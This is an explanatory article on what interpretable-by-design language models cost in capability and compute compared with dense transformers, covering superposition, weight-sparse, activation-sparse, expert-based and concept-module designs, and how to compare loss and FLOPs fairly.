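# What interpretable-by-design language models cost in capability and compute compared with dense transformers

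## What is a decomposable architecture, and why might it cost something?

A decomposable architecture is a neural network designed and trained so that its computation splits into parts people can understand separately. In an ordinary language model, training sets billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably identify which of them produced a given answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, mostly try to reverse-engineer finished models. Designers of decomposable architectures instead change the model itself, for instance by forcing most of its internal connections to zero. Such a constraint can make the model worse at predicting text or increase the computation needed to train and run it. Published estimates of these drawbacks range from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in computation.

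### Transformers, loss and compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through the model's layers in order, and each layer adds its output to it. A layer has two components, attention and a feed-forward component. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for a pronoun can pick up information about the noun it refers to. The feed-forward component works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values the nonlinear function produces are the outputs of the layer's neurons.

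Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the two terms in the bracket are the contributions of layer $k$'s attention and feed-forward components. Because the contributions add, researchers can ask how much each component contributed. Separating the contributions within a component is harder.

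The entries of the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. Activations are the values the model computes as it processes a particular text, and they change with every token. Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero, so most possible connections do not exist; density is the share of weights that are nonzero. Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on each token, though the weights may all be nonzero. A dense transformer is the ordinary kind, in which nearly all weights are nonzero and all of them are used to process every token.

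Training lowers the loss, the average prediction error per token. The loss on a single token is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3 nats, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each weight the model uses on a token takes roughly two FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, because the error signal also has to travel backwards through the network.

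*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes the neural scaling law as the finding that loss falls as a power law with model size. This is often written as $L(N) = L_{\min} + A N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and the second term is the reducible loss, the part that more resources can remove. With $\alpha = 0.1$, increasing the parameters tenfold still leaves 79% of the reducible loss. Similar curves hold for data and compute, so closing a small gap in loss can require many times more compute.

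### Why dense models are hard to take apart

The obvious unit to study is the neuron. A researcher could label a neuron "blue" if it were active only on that word and if changing its value changed what the model wrote about blue things. Some neurons are like this, but most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French, and usually corresponds to a direction in activation space.

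Suppose a network has to store five features, each either on or off, in two dimensions. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the network spaces them 72 degrees apart, like the spokes of a regular pentagon. It stores a feature by adding that feature's spoke to the hidden vector, and reads it by measuring how far the hidden vector points along the spoke. When one feature is on, its own spoke reads 1, the two neighbouring spokes read 0.31 and the two far spokes read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading, replacing negatives with zero and rescaling leaves only the correct feature on. The scheme fails when features coincide. If two features that are not neighbours are on together, both read as off, and the feature between them reads as on at about half strength. But if each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently, two or more coincide on only about 0.1% of inputs.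 A network that used its two dimensions to store two of the features and dropped the other three would make errors on about 3% of inputs.

Networks learn such arrangements through training alone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, trained small ReLU networks on artificial features of this sort. When the five features appeared often, the network represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When they appeared rarely, it represented more of them, with some interference between them.

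The idea that superposition occurs in large language models is less settled than its popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which two features are stored along perpendicular directions that are both rotated 45 degrees relative to the neurons. Each neuron responds to both features, yet the features do not overlap and no information is lost. A design that only realigns features with neurons therefore loses no capability, but one that forbids overlap may lose a great deal.

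Explaining a model's behaviour also requires knowing how its neurons and features connect. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of small models trained on Python code, describes an unusually clean circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across the study's test tasks, circuits from dense models of comparable loss were roughly 16 times larger than those from the sparse models.

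### The argument that decomposability must cost something

If overlap lets a network store more features per dimension, forbidding it means either dropping features or adding dimensions. The pentagon network would need five dimensions instead of two. Widening a dense model quickly increases the compute it needs, because the number of weights in a matrix is the product of its two widths. Multiplying both widths by 2.5 gives about six times as many weights.

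How much a network gains from storing several features in one number depends on how rare those features are. Shi and colleagues work out an exact case in which two independent on/off features, each on with probability $p$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value is read as the first feature and a negative value as the second. This readout fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. It then gets both wrong, so the total expected error is $2p^2$. Reserving the number for the first feature and always guessing "off" for the second gives an error of $p$. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ the error is fifty times smaller.

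Many features of language are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store facts about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. A dimension reserved for one such person would be inactive nearly all the time. The researchers easily removed superposition from their toy models by penalizing hidden activations, but the loss went up, and they expected that doing the same in real models with a fixed number of neurons would reduce performance a lot.

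Liu and colleagues applied this idea to scaling. In a toy network similar to Anthropic's, they varied the amount of superposition using weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights. At equal width, the networks with more superposition had lower loss. Under strong superposition, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the width $m$ across a wide range of feature frequencies. Under weak superposition, the loss was roughly the total frequency of the features left out. If the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, that loss falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width would halve the loss under strong superposition but cut it by only about 13% under weak superposition. Preventing features from overlapping could therefore put a model at a disadvantage that grows with width.

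The evidence for this most worrying version of the argument comes from a network that only reconstructs artificial features and has no transformer layers. The same researchers also examined four families of open language models, which fit the strong-superposition prediction. But all four families have strong superposition, so the comparison includes no language model without it.

### Why the cost might be small

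A constraint may reduce performance very little if it only selects among equally good solutions. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) describes such a case. Its networks had to recover 512 rare features from a 64-dimensional input using a layer of 1,024 neurons. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but represented the features very differently. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic; at the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron of their own. Starting each neuron with a negative bias, an offset that keeps it inactive unless its input is strong, also steered training towards solutions with fewer polysemantic neurons. On a second task, computing absolute values, the networks with fewer polysemantic neurons reached a lower loss than the others.

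The model had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, so no neuron had to represent more than one feature. Jermyn and colleagues acknowledge that extra neurons require more computation, and when they tried to offset this by making the model sparse in a simple way, the loss rose substantially. Their result is good evidence that a model with enough neurons can give each feature its own neuron without increasing the loss. But a language model might need many more neurons to do this, because its number of features is unknown and plausibly far larger than its number of neurons.

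Elhage and colleagues raise a better objection to their own argument. The case for superposition is based on the number of neurons, but developers pay for FLOPs. If a model spent compute only on the neurons active on the current token, a neuron shared by ten rare features could be replaced by ten neurons with one feature each. This would add few FLOPs, because at most one of the ten is usually active. Elhage and colleagues say this limit is probably too optimistic, and Shi and colleagues note that Elhage's preliminary comparison in its favour came without a protocol or numerical results.

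A later experiment points the same way. According to the survey, Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into a larger number of sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On small logical tasks, the networks became both less polysemantic and more accurate. Random splits did nearly as well as chosen ones, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having more neurons with fewer connections, regardless of which features each neuron received. Networks with the same number of nonzero weights can still differ in running time.

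Training tends to settle near the amount of superposition that minimizes the loss, where a small change in superposition barely raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it should be possible to reduce superposition somewhat with almost no increase in loss. The argument covers only slight reductions, not removing superposition altogether.

The toy models are fairly strong evidence that decomposability requires extra width. Whether it must also require extra compute is still unclear, and depends on how a design obtains that width.

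### Four families of design

Weight-sparse models set most weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao and colleagues kept as few as about one weight in a thousand nonzero, which let them widen the model without adding nonzero weights. They estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of comparable capability. This family exposes the most of its internal computation, because researchers can trace a behaviour connection by connection through both the attention and feed-forward layers. On harder tasks, however, some concepts remain spread across several neurons.

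Activation-sparse models let only a few neurons be active on each token. This shows which neurons took part in a prediction and makes each one more likely to have an identifiable meaning. But the weights may still be dense, in which case each active neuron is connected to all the neurons in neighboring layers, and why it activated is as hard to trace as in a dense model.

Expert-based models build on the mixture of experts, a design whose layers contain many sub-networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Neurons that serve only German text, for example, need not run on French. Researchers can inspect the router's choices, but each expert is an ordinary dense network inside, so Gao and colleagues count mixtures of experts as weight-dense. How much the routing reveals about the model's computation depends on how small and specialised the experts are.

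Models with a concept module have an extra layer before the output that expresses the model's state as a sum of labelled concepts, learned concepts and a remainder. A reader can see which concepts contributed to a prediction. However, the layers that computed those concepts can be as opaque as in any dense transformer, and the remainder does not correspond to any named concept.

These designs differ in how much of a model's computation they explain. For example, when a model closes a string with a double quotation mark, a weight-sparse design can offer a path from the opening mark to the output, with every connection on it. A concept module could show at most that something like "inside a double-quoted string" was present near the end of the network. That may be enough for a user who wants to know which topics influenced an answer, and it is good news for that user if the module needs little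 extra compute and sacrifices little capability. Elhage and colleagues had the more demanding aim of listing every feature in a model, so that they could claim that certain kinds of circuit, such as one for deliberate deception, do not exist in it. A concept module on top of an opaque network cannot support that claim, so even if adding one takes little compute or capability, that is no evidence that the deeper decomposition could do the same.

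## How can the cost be compared fairly?

Gao and colleagues estimated that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense ones, whereas Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, concluded that sparse models can match the best dense model with eight to ten times less training compute. The estimates differ partly because the second is for networks that keep 25% to 40% of their weights, far more than Gao's sparsest models do. The two groups also held different things equal. Wu and colleagues trained every model repeatedly on the same limited collection of text and asked how little compute a sparse model needs to reach the lowest loss a dense model can reach on it. A dense model's last small improvements toward that loss take a great deal of compute, so any design that learns a little more from repeated text will appear to need much less.

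### What to hold equal

A weight-sparse model with 120 million nonzero weights at 93.75% sparsity has 1.92 billion weights in total, because fifteen in every sixteen are zero. This setting is within the range Wu and colleagues trained. The right dense model to compare it with depends on which quantity is held equal.

| Held equal | Dense counterpart | Which design gains |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.92 billion weights | Dense, because none of its weights are zero |
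| Nonzero parameters | 120 million weights | Sparse, because training can place its weights anywhere in larger matrices |
| Training tokens | Any size, same text | Depends on how often the text repeats |
| FLOPs counted on nonzero weights | 120 million weights, same number of tokens | Sparse, because its zeros count as free |
| FLOPs the hardware executes | 1.92 billion weights, same number of tokens | Dense, on hardware that multiplies by the zeros |
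| Wall-clock time | Whatever trains in the same time on the same chips | Dense, on current chips |
| Loss | Any size that reaches the same loss | Neither, provided the comparison also reports compute |

Matching total parameters also disadvantages mixtures of experts, because the total includes idle experts, and small models with a concept module, because the module takes up a larger share of their parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the developer Guide Labs, puts the module at about 89% of all parameters when the underlying network has 10 million, but only 4% in the company's 8-billion-parameter model.

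Comparing models with the same number of nonzero parameters favours the sparser one, because the positions of its weights carry information as well as their values. In the example, where one-sixteenth of the weights are nonzero, their positions carry about 5.4 bits per nonzero weight. Wu and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of nonzero weights, loss fell mildly as sparsity increased, then levelled off or rose slightly.

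The number of nonzero weights can also change during training. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) started with dense models and gradually removed the smallest weights. A comparison based on the final count would ignore the larger network in which much of the learning happened. When they matched sparse and dense models on the average count over training, each pair reached a similar loss. Gao and colleagues also started fully dense when training the OpenAI models, and reduced the number of nonzero weights linearly over the first half of training. For a final density of 0.1%, that schedule gives an average density of about 25%. Even a chip that skipped every zero would therefore save only about three quarters of the training compute, although it could save far more when running the finished model.

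Comparing models at equal training tokens is fair when text is plentiful. When text is scarce and training repeats it, the comparison favours some designs over others. Wu and colleagues fitted a constant that is higher when repeated text loses its value more slowly. It rose from 4.4 for dense models to about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. By contrast, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data.

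The two ways of counting FLOPs can differ enormously. For a model with $N$ nonzero weights and sparsity $S$, trained on $D$ tokens, the approximate counts are

$$C_{\text{counted}} = 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{executed}} = \frac{6ND}{1-S}.$$

The second formula applies when the hardware still multiplies by the zeros, as current chips mostly do when the zeros form irregular patterns. Its count is 16 times the first formula's at 93.75% sparsity and 1,000 times at 99.9%. Jin and colleagues reported the smaller count but acknowledged that their software only masked the pruned weights, so the real compute could be up to five times higher at 80% sparsity. Averaged over a whole run, the factor is closer to 2.5 because their models began dense.

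Counted FLOPs are the better measure of whether sparsity requires more compute in principle. Executed FLOPs are closer to what a developer pays for compute today, and wall-clock time is closer still, because it includes slowdowns that neither FLOP count includes. For example, Gao and colleagues used attention heads only 16 channels wide, which seemed to make the heads easier to interpret but used the hardware less efficiently. Wall-clock time also depends on how much work engineers have put into the software, so it can make a new design look slower than it would be after more optimisation.

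Researchers can match models on loss without choosing a size in advance, but the result depends on what they then compare. Gao, for example, compared circuit sizes in models matched on loss. This is a sound test of interpretability, but it leaves out the extra compute that the sparse model needed to reach that loss.

### Turning a loss gap into compute

The compute multiplier is how many times more compute a design needs to match a dense transformer's loss. The most reliable way to find it is to train both designs at several compute budgets and compare the budgets at which they reach the same loss. But researchers often have only the gap in loss at one budget and have to convert it to a multiplier.

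Suppose the dense model's loss follows a power law, $L(C) = aC^{-\alpha}$, and the new design, trained with the same compute $C$, ends with a loss $r$ times higher. A dense model would have reached that higher loss with a smaller budget, $C/m$, where $m$ is the multiplier:

$$a\left(\frac{C}{m}\right)^{-\alpha} = r\,aC^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = r^{1/\alpha}.$$

Madsen and colleagues fitted $\alpha = 0.060$ for an ordinary autoregressive transformer, which predicts each token from those before it. They trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets (an IsoFLOP sweep), estimated the lowest loss at each budget, and fitted a power law to the four results. With that exponent, a loss 1.7% higher corresponds to $m = 1.017^{1/0.060}$, or about 1.3 times the compute. Conversely, 100 times the compute corresponds to a loss ratio of $100^{0.060}$, about 1.32, and 1,000 times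 to about 1.51.

For a dense model with a loss of 2.5 nats, a 1.7% gap in loss is only 0.04 nats. A hundredfold compute penalty corresponds to a gap of 0.8 nats, enough to cut the typical probability of the correct token from about 8% to under 4%. Because the exponent relating loss to compute is small, each extra 1% of loss is equivalent to about 18% more compute.

The conversion is much less reliable for large gaps, mainly because the power law has no irreducible term. It assumes that enough compute could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, which is false for text that nobody could predict perfectly. When Madsen and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor to the same transformer, the floor came out at 1.857 nats. If $L'$ is the new design's loss, $L$ the dense model's and $L_\infty$ the floor, the conversion becomes

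$$m = \left(\frac{L' - L_\infty}{L - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0.233$ gives both curves the same slope at 2.5 nats. At that loss, a 1.7% gap still converts to about 1.3 times the compute, but a 32% gap converts to about 30 times instead of 100. For a stronger dense model at 2.0 nats, close to the floor, a 1.7% gap converts to about 2.5 times. The same percentage gap can therefore mean a larger compute penalty as models improve.

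The floor is uncertain, but leaving it out can produce large errors. Madsen and colleagues used small models to predict the loss of their largest, Steerling-8B. It has a concept module and learns by filling in masked tokens. A pure power law predicted a loss of about 2.25 nats, and a curve with a floor predicted 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72.

The exponent also comes from one collection of web text. Gao and colleagues trained on Python code, where loss may fall at a different rate, so these figures cannot be used to convert their loss gaps into compute. And if the new design's loss falls with compute at a different rate from the dense model's, the compute multiplier changes with scale.

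### How comparisons mislead

Researchers often tune one side of a comparison more carefully than the other. *M3Former* (2026), a paper on how layers pass information to one another, reports that two rival methods raised the loss of a small mixture of experts by 0.024 and 0.133. Both ran with settings chosen for dense models. The second method's developers had reported gains with their own settings, so the choice of settings may explain why it made the model worse here.

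Sparse models can also look worse than they are if they are trained with settings tuned for dense ones. Wu and colleagues found that the best learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, was about four times the dense value at 75% sparsity and eight times at 87.5%. But Jin and colleagues found that dense settings worked almost as well as any others for their sparse models, perhaps because those models started out dense. A poorly tuned dense baseline makes the sparse model look better than it is. In Wu's tests of a dense model with 1.92 billion parameters, a learning rate 16% below the best one raised the loss by about 0.8%. By the power-law conversion, making up that difference would take 14% more compute.

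Chance also affects the comparison. Two runs of the same design end with slightly different losses if they use different random seeds, which set the starting weights and usually the order of the data. Jin and colleagues compared one sparse and one dense model at about a billion parameters and reported final scores of 2.44 and 2.46. (They label these perplexity, but the values fit losses in nats.) Taken at face value, the difference is equivalent to roughly 14% of the compute, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether it came from the sparsity or the seed.

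Comparisons with published models usually mix several differences. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute. This shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not how much the module itself reduces capability or adds compute, because the other models also differ in their training data and methods. The IsoFLOP sweep is much better evidence, since it compares the same kind of network with and without the module, trained on the same data.

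Benchmark averages also distinguish poorly between models at the small sizes where most of this research happens. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* tested models with up to a billion active parameters. Their accuracy stayed near chance on every downstream task except HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending. Two models near chance will get similar scores even if one predicts text much better, so a tie between small models is weak evidence that a constraint doesn't reduce capability, and loss is a more sensitive measure.

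A dense transformer may be the wrong baseline for a commercial decision. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe mixtures of experts as standard in leading systems, citing Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that 7-billion-parameter mixtures beat their dense equivalents on every type of benchmark when 20% of the parameters were active. At other activation rates, they did worse than dense models on average. If a good mixture needs, say, a third of the dense model's compute, a design that needs 1.3 times the dense model's compute needs about 4 times the mixture's. The dense baseline is still the right one for measuring what a constraint does to an ordinary transformer, but it can understate what a developer would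 give up.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are not steps in a mathematical argument or facts about obscure people. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in mathematical reasoning or in recall of obscure facts.

The best direct comparison for moderate weight sparsity found almost no loss in average capability, but the evidence is limited. Jin and colleagues compared a pair of billion-parameter models, one dense and one 50% sparse, on five tests of reasoning and common sense. The sparse model averaged 42.42% and the dense model 42.45%. The sparse model was 1.9 points ahead at predicting the last word of a passage and 1.6 points behind on the harder set of science questions. Both models scored close to chance on those science questions and on a test of resolving pronouns, so two of the five tests could hardly have revealed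 a difference between them.

Mixtures of experts give clearer evidence that models with equal loss can differ in capability. Nakamura and colleagues trained families of them on 125 billion tokens, varying the width, the number of experts and the number active on each token. Accuracy on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, closely followed training loss, but mathematical reasoning did not. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more compute on each token solved more grade-school mathematics problems. Adding experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed kept lowering the training loss, but past a certain point it worsened the mathematics results. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra compute at answering time removed the pattern.

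*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found a narrower exception. Across several levels of expert sparsity, downstream error followed pretraining loss closely on most kinds of task, but sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than their loss predicted. The paper suggests this is because sparser models spend less compute on each token when they answer. This fits Nakamura's results, but Nakamura and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate or the starting weights could produce a similar gap between memorization and reasoning, so sparsity is not the only possible cause.

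It is unclear whether extreme weight sparsity has the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse models and dense models mostly struggle with the same tokens, which is mild evidence against a large hidden difference. But their tasks were simple choices between two continuations of Python code, and the weight-sparse model in Jin's downstream tests was 500 times as dense as the sparsest OpenAI models. For those models, a compute multiplier based on loss could understate the compute needed to match a dense model at multi-step reasoning.

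## How much capability does weight sparsity cost?

The estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense ones comes from a single OpenAI project. Gao and colleagues released their paper in November 2025, and it appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. To get circuits simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, they accepted a very inefficient training method. The inefficiency comes partly from lost capability and partly from time spent multiplying by zero.

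### Training a model that is mostly zeros

The project's models are transformers in the style of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Most experiments use 8 layers, a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide and a context of 256 tokens. The training text is Python code generated by two larger OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python.

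At each training step, the AdamW optimiser updates every weight, as it would in a dense model. The training code then keeps only the largest entries of each matrix by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, and the rule also applies to biases and token embeddings. AdamW still tracks gradients for the zeroed weights, so they can become nonzero again later. But each one restarts from zero at every step, so a single update has to make it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving weight.

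Gao and colleagues start training with a dense model and gradually lower the limit on nonzero weights. This phase takes up 80% of training for the largest and sparsest models. Sparser models also need larger updates, so the team multiplies the learning rate by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. Without this learning-rate adjustment, starting dense brought no benefit.

The finished models also differ from ordinary transformers in ways other than their sparse weights. At various points inside each layer, only the largest quarter of the activations are kept. Each neuron keeps at least four connections, which should prevent neurons from becoming permanently inactive but raised the loss. The researchers also added a dense table of how often each token follows each other token, which lowers the loss and means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. With a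 vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, while the most restricted models have only 0.9 million nonzero weights. The compute estimate therefore applies to all these changes together, although weight sparsity is the main one.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 two-choice tasks, including the one about quotation marks. In another, the model has to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable began as a set and with `+=` if it began as a string. In a third, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another.

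For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest part of the model that still performs well. It works on nodes, which are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each node has an adjustable number that acts as a switch. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the algorithm freezes the node's activation at its average over the training text, a procedure known as mean ablation. The algorithm adjusts all the switches together to minimise

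$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes still working, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm borrows the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The size of the circuit is then the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes, averaged across tasks with a geometric mean.

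Pruning gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, because a better search might find a smaller one. The researchers ran 256 pruning attempts for each combination of model and task. Even so, they had to remove some useless nodes by hand from the circuits they studied closely.

Part of the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models of equal pretraining loss comes from measuring size by the number of connections. In a dense model, every neuron left after pruning connects to every remaining channel, so 40 neurons reading from 40 channels have 1,600 connections. A sparse model whose 40 neurons each read from only two or three of those channels would have about 100 connections but just as many neurons to understand. Fewer connections still make a behaviour easier to trace by hand.

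*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication from Anthropic's fellows programme, counted nodes instead of connections in two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. So the advantage isn't just a result of counting connections, but it varies by task.

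The circuits that Gao and colleagues describe in detail are also much simpler than average. The quotation-mark circuit has 9 connections, while the averages in their main comparison of model sizes range from roughly 500 to 4,000.

### Trading capability for smaller circuits

The models in that comparison have 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, and 7.4 million to 1.9 billion weights in total. Their pretraining losses range from roughly 0.9 to 1.3 nats, so the best models typically give the correct next token a probability of about 41% and the worst about 27%. The table summarises the effect of each change. Its training compute figures assume that the hardware does not skip multiplications by zero.

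| Change | Loss | Circuits | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller | Unchanged |
| More total weights, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller | Higher |
| More training tokens | Better | Generally larger | Higher |

Removing connections from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but reduces its capability. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both capability and circuit size. Gao and colleagues attribute this to having more possible places for each connection and fewer connections per neuron.

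Widening the model is also the source of the extra compute. Going from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion total weights leaves the number of nonzero weights unchanged, but ordinary hardware then does about 257 times as much work on each token. That increase alone is within the range of 100 to 1,000 times.

Longer training is the usual way to improve a small model, but it can make a sparse model harder to interpret. The researchers found that extra tokens lowered the loss and generally made the pruned circuits larger. They do not explain why. A model trained for longer may learn more ways of doing the same task, so that pruning has to keep more of them. A sparse model that catches up with a dense one through longer training may therefore lose some of its advantage in interpretability, so a compute multiplier means little unless it is reported with the circuit size at which the models were compared.

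### What does "100 to 1,000 times" count?

Gao and colleagues give the range in one sentence of their limitations section, where they write that sparse models need that much more "training and inference compute than dense models of comparable capability". They do not derive the range or say which density or loss it refers to, and they publish no graph of loss against compute for the two kinds of model. The copy they posted on OpenAI's website contains the same sentence without further explanation, and the ICML abstract has no figure for compute.

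The range of 100 to 1,000 times could refer to nonzero operations, to all the operations the hardware executes, or to time on a GPU. We can rule out the first by considering a model at the sparse end of the study, with 1.9 billion weights, of which 1.9 million are nonzero. If the range counted only nonzero operations, a dense model that used 100 times fewer operations would have 19,000 weights, about nine for each token in the vocabulary, and one that used 1,000 times fewer would have 1,900, less than one per token. Models that small could hardly match the sparse model's predictions. If the range counts all executed operations, the equivalent dense model has between 1.9 million and 19 million weights, which is believable.

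The researchers give one range for both training and inference, which also suggests that they counted executed operations. Training starts dense, so the average density over a run is about 250 times that of the sparsest finished models. If the researchers had counted only nonzero operations, the multipliers for training and inference would differ by the same factor.

On this reading, the estimate is much weaker evidence of lost capability than it first appears. For a finished model, the number of nonzero operations is the number of executed operations multiplied by the density.

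| Density | Executed operations, relative to dense | Nonzero operations, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | 0.1 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 1 time |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 1 time |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 times | 10 times |

If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a sparse model that executes 1,000 times as many operations as an equally capable dense model performs about the same number of nonzero operations. Its nonzero weights are then as useful, on average, as the dense model's weights, and all the extra computation comes from multiplying by zero. At the lower end of the range, 100 times as many operations, the sparse model would need only a tenth as many nonzero operations as the dense one. But if the upper end refers to models with one nonzero weight in a hundred, those models need ten times as many nonzero operations and would be far less efficient than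 dense models even on a chip that skipped every zero.

The published estimate isn't enough to tell which of these is right. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed kept lowering the loss, which gives some support to the more optimistic cases. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this benefit was smaller and eventually stopped, but their models were all much less sparse than OpenAI's.

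Drori's models have similar proportions. The dense one has 1.4 million weights, and the three sparse ones have between 0.5 million and 1.3 million nonzero weights in matrices with roughly 32 million to 450 million entries. Running the sparse models densely therefore takes about 23 to 320 times as many operations as running the dense model. Drori did not match the models on pretraining loss, so these ratios don't measure how much more compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. They do show that a sparse model can easily take hundreds of times as many operations as a dense one with about the same number of nonzero weights.

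If Gao and colleagues meant GPU time, slow software may account for some of the penalty. Drori's code, which closely follows theirs, trained about three times as fast as the version they released.

### Which causes of the inefficiency look fixable?

Beyond the hardware's poor handling of irregular zeros, Gao and colleagues name several causes and see considerable room for improvement.

Many neurons in their models are dead, meaning they never activate and use compute without contributing anything. The researchers hope better ways of restarting them will help. This looks fixable, but the possible gain is limited. If half the neurons were dead, removing them would save at most about half of the compute in the feed-forward layers. Dead neurons could explain a hundredfold penalty only if nearly all neurons were dead.

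Training also does a poor job of exploring which connections to keep, probably partly because it resets small weights to zero after every step. A connection that would need a hundred steps of slow growth to become useful loses its progress at each step. A better rule might reach the same loss with a smaller total size, which would directly reduce the number of operations executed. This could be the most valuable fix, but it is also the least certain. The researchers tried one well-known alternative, which learns the pattern of zeros through a smooth approximation, and it gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

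The narrow attention heads are a deliberate choice, and a developer could widen them immediately. This would save time, but it is unclear how much interpretability would be lost, because the researchers have only anecdotal evidence that narrow heads are easier to interpret.

Starting dense looks easier to avoid. Gao and colleagues reached a similar final loss when they removed most of the connections within the first few training steps. However, their largest and sparsest models did better with a longer transition from dense to sparse, so removing connections early may fail at the sizes where it would save the most compute. It also saves no compute until the hardware can skip zeros.

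Better optimisation could plausibly recover a modest factor of the lost efficiency, perhaps more if someone finds a much better way to choose which connections to keep. Training would still spend compute multiplying by zero weights, and the researchers argue that hardware for irregular sparsity will never be as efficient as hardware for dense matrices.

### What does the price buy?

Other methods also try to find sparse connections between features. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that removing weights outright is appealing because it guarantees sparse interactions and no interference weights, which are useless connections that exist only because features overlap. He calls the extra training compute this requires "a terrible cost".

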